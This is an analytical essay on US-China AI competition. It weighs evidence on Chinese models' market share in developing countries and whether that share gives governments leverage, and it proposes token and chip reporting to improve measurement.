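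That pattern may be changing as costs rise. Rhodium Group reports that the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by defaulting to Chinese open-weight models, while its developers' token use grew rapidly. One company is weak evidence about the market, but many similar cases among large buyers would show that the Chinese lead had spread beyond routing platforms. The most direct confirmation would be Chinese models supplying most of the API tokens that companies outside China buy, including tokens bought directly from developers and clouds.

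### China's position in developing countries

This claim should be tested against the share of users in each developing country, and "winning" should mean more than growing quickly from a low base. RAND's website data is evidence of fast growth. In Yemen, for example, Chinese services' share of visits rose from 5.1 percent in 2024 to 35.3 percent in the first eight months of 2025.

But the same data contradicts the claim that China was ahead. Wang and Siler-Evans found that American services had about 80 percent or more of visits in all but 11 of the 135 countries. Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share are higher, but among the countries where that share is highest, Belarus is the only one outside China where DeepSeek has a majority.

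Measures of global AI use should give large countries more weight than small ones. Lang and colleagues rank India second among the markets of both OpenAI and Anthropic. India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, more than ten times the number of DeepSeek users that Microsoft's figures imply for Belarus, Cuba and Russia combined. A map that colours each country by its Chinese share would make those three countries look far more important than India.

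China has a stronger position in other kinds of infrastructure. Since 2018, Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the richer economies, according to Rhodium Group. Lang and colleagues report that China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South. These ties could help Chinese companies sell AI, but they aren't measures of AI use. So far, Huawei has largely failed to turn its telecoms business into exports of AI chips.

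Phones may matter more, because RAND's website data would miss people who use DeepSeek only through an app. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (ClickOrlando, 2026) reports that in many places where DeepSeek was common, it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. The conclusion that China is gaining but not winning would be wrong if app data showed a Chinese majority in several large markets such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Because RAND's data ends in August 2025, an analyst should repeat this test before using the conclusion for 2027.

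### Market share and government leverage

Many people care about market share because they expect it to give a government leverage, meaning the ability to make another country do something by threatening to withhold or change the AI it supplies. A government could also gain influence without making threats.

Wang and Siler-Evans give four reasons why foreign users matter. Foreign users bring in revenue that helps pay the huge fixed costs of developing AI. Their conversations can supply training data in many languages. A widely used supplier has more say over international standards. If people use American models, foreign governments have fewer chances to spy on them through AI.

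Other analysts expect countries to become dependent on their suppliers. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* compares AI infrastructure to the Suez Canal. Britain opposed the canal's construction but bought Egypt's 44 percent shareholding in 1875, after British trade came to rely on it. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, argue that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology. They recommend that the United States support its own open models and encourage permissive licences.

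The main objection to treating a large share of use as leverage is that users can easily switch. In RAND's data, Chinese chatbots' share of visits peaked in February 2025 and fell by more than half over the next six months. A government that gained leverage from that peak would have lost most of it by the end of the summer.

RAND's figures are weaker evidence of switching than they appear. Visits to American services kept growing during DeepSeek's surge, so many people probably tried DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT. The data also mostly covers people using free chatbots, who can change services in seconds, unlike a hospital that has tested a model for two years and connected it to patient records.

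Rhodium Group offers better evidence for the objection. It judges that model suppliers can't easily lock customers in, because many companies already run several models at once and switching models is far easier than replacing hardware. The supplier of an open-weight model also can't withdraw a version that a customer has downloaded. A large share for Chinese open-weight models therefore gives Beijing little power to cut users off, though China could still gain influence over standards or stop releasing new versions.

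Closed models are easier to cut off. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 model, and the company had to suspend it for every customer. Because the order was a security measure, it shows that the US government can stop access, but not that it can win concessions by threatening to. The order also encouraged foreign governments and companies to look for alternatives. The Atlantic Council commission finds that European and other partners already fear an American "kill switch", which is pushing them towards digital sovereignty. Using this leverage can therefore reduce the US market share that created it.

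American leverage is most visible in chips. Rhodium Group reports that the United States has made some trade deals conditional on partners aligning with its export controls. American threats also stopped Huawei's small volume of chip exports. They worked because governments risked losing access to American chips and no other country could supply comparable ones in large numbers, not because of market share alone.

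Equal market shares in rare earths and AI models would give China very different amounts of leverage, because Chinese rare earths take much longer to replace. China has used its dominance in rare earths to put pressure on the United States, and new mines outside China take about eight years to develop on average. But a developer using a routing platform can replace a Chinese model by changing its name in the code.

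To judge leverage, an analyst should therefore measure the following:

- **Switching costs.** These include the time and money needed to move to another supplier. For models, most of the cost may be testing and retraining staff. For chips, Lang and colleagues say that most working AI code written for Nvidia's CUDA software would need rewriting for Huawei's equivalent.
- **Contract length.** The three largest American cloud companies have more than $1.4 trillion in contracted future revenue, Lang and colleagues report. That equals nearly four years of their combined cloud revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. But much of it probably comes from American AI developers, so it is weak evidence of foreign dependence.
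- **Control over access and updates.** A supplier has much more control over a model that it runs itself than over one that customers have downloaded.
- **Substitutes.** These should come from another country, because a government that can cut off one of its companies' models can usually cut off the others too.

These factors can outweigh market share. Suppose one ministry uses a foreign chatbot for all its AI work. Losing access would cost it $1 million a month, but it could switch in two weeks for $200,000, so a cutoff would cost $700,000 in total. Another ministry uses foreign chips for only a fifth of its AI work. Losing them would cost $500,000 a month for 18 months, plus $5 million for replacements, or $14 million in total. The second ministry depends on foreign technology for a much smaller share of its work, but a cutoff would cost it 20 times as much.

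A large share can give a government leverage, but only where replacement is slow and the government controls the supply. The claim that share gives leverage is well supported for advanced chips, plausible for cloud computing and closed models in critical systems, and weak for free chatbots and downloaded models. Evidence that a government had won a concession by threatening to restrict access to an easily replaced model would challenge this conclusion.

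### Data that would narrow the ranges

Monthly reports from the largest AI companies on how many tokens they processed, broken down by the customer's country and the model developer's country, would help most with questions about use. The reports would separate new text from cache reads, and customers' requests from those made by the company's own products. Reports from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon would cover much of the direct API traffic that OpenRouter misses. The US Commerce Department could collect them, while China's National Data Administration could publish a similar breakdown of its existing total. An international body such as the OECD could check that the definitions matched.

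Some companies already publish data by country, but in different formats. Anthropic (2025) analysed a million Claude conversations using a method designed to protect privacy, and reported use across more than 150 countries, with the United States accounting for 21.6 percent. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares Anthropic's data on Claude use, OpenAI's country rankings and Microsoft's adoption rates with a separate measure of countries' exposure to AI. After matching, it had usable data for 114 countries from Anthropic, 88 from OpenAI and 106 from Microsoft. The three companies' figures measure different things, so adding them together would not give American suppliers' share.

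Operators of large data centres could report how many of each type of chip they have, where the chips are and which country's companies rent them. This would show how much of the unassigned compute is American and, more importantly, how much capacity Chinese companies use abroad. The Commerce Department already has some of the data from export licences and checks on buyers. It has also attached reporting conditions to large chip purchases by companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. CSIS proposes that the Treasury and Commerce departments use such records for an annual assessment of how China finances its AI industry. The departments could add an estimate of chips by location and user at little extra cost.

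Companies could report tokens at little extra cost because they already count them to bill API customers. Reporting chips would cost more, since small operators may not keep detailed records and chips change owners. A reporting threshold of, say, 1,000 H100e per site would exempt most small operators while still covering most of the world's AI compute.

Confidentiality is harder to protect. If only two companies sell AI in a country, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to learn the other's. Statistical offices face the same problem with other industries, and usually combine small countries or withhold figures that would reveal one company's sales. They could also publish token shares as ranges after a six-month delay. Chip locations are more sensitive because they could help an attacker choose targets, so governments should publish only national totals.

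Foreign customers may also object to an American agency knowing where their chips are and who uses them, especially if they already fear a kill switch. They might be more willing to report to their own governments, which would share only totals. Smugglers would still lie or fail to report, so customs data and investigations would still be needed. Token reports would also miss self-hosted models, for which a survey of large companies is probably the best available source.
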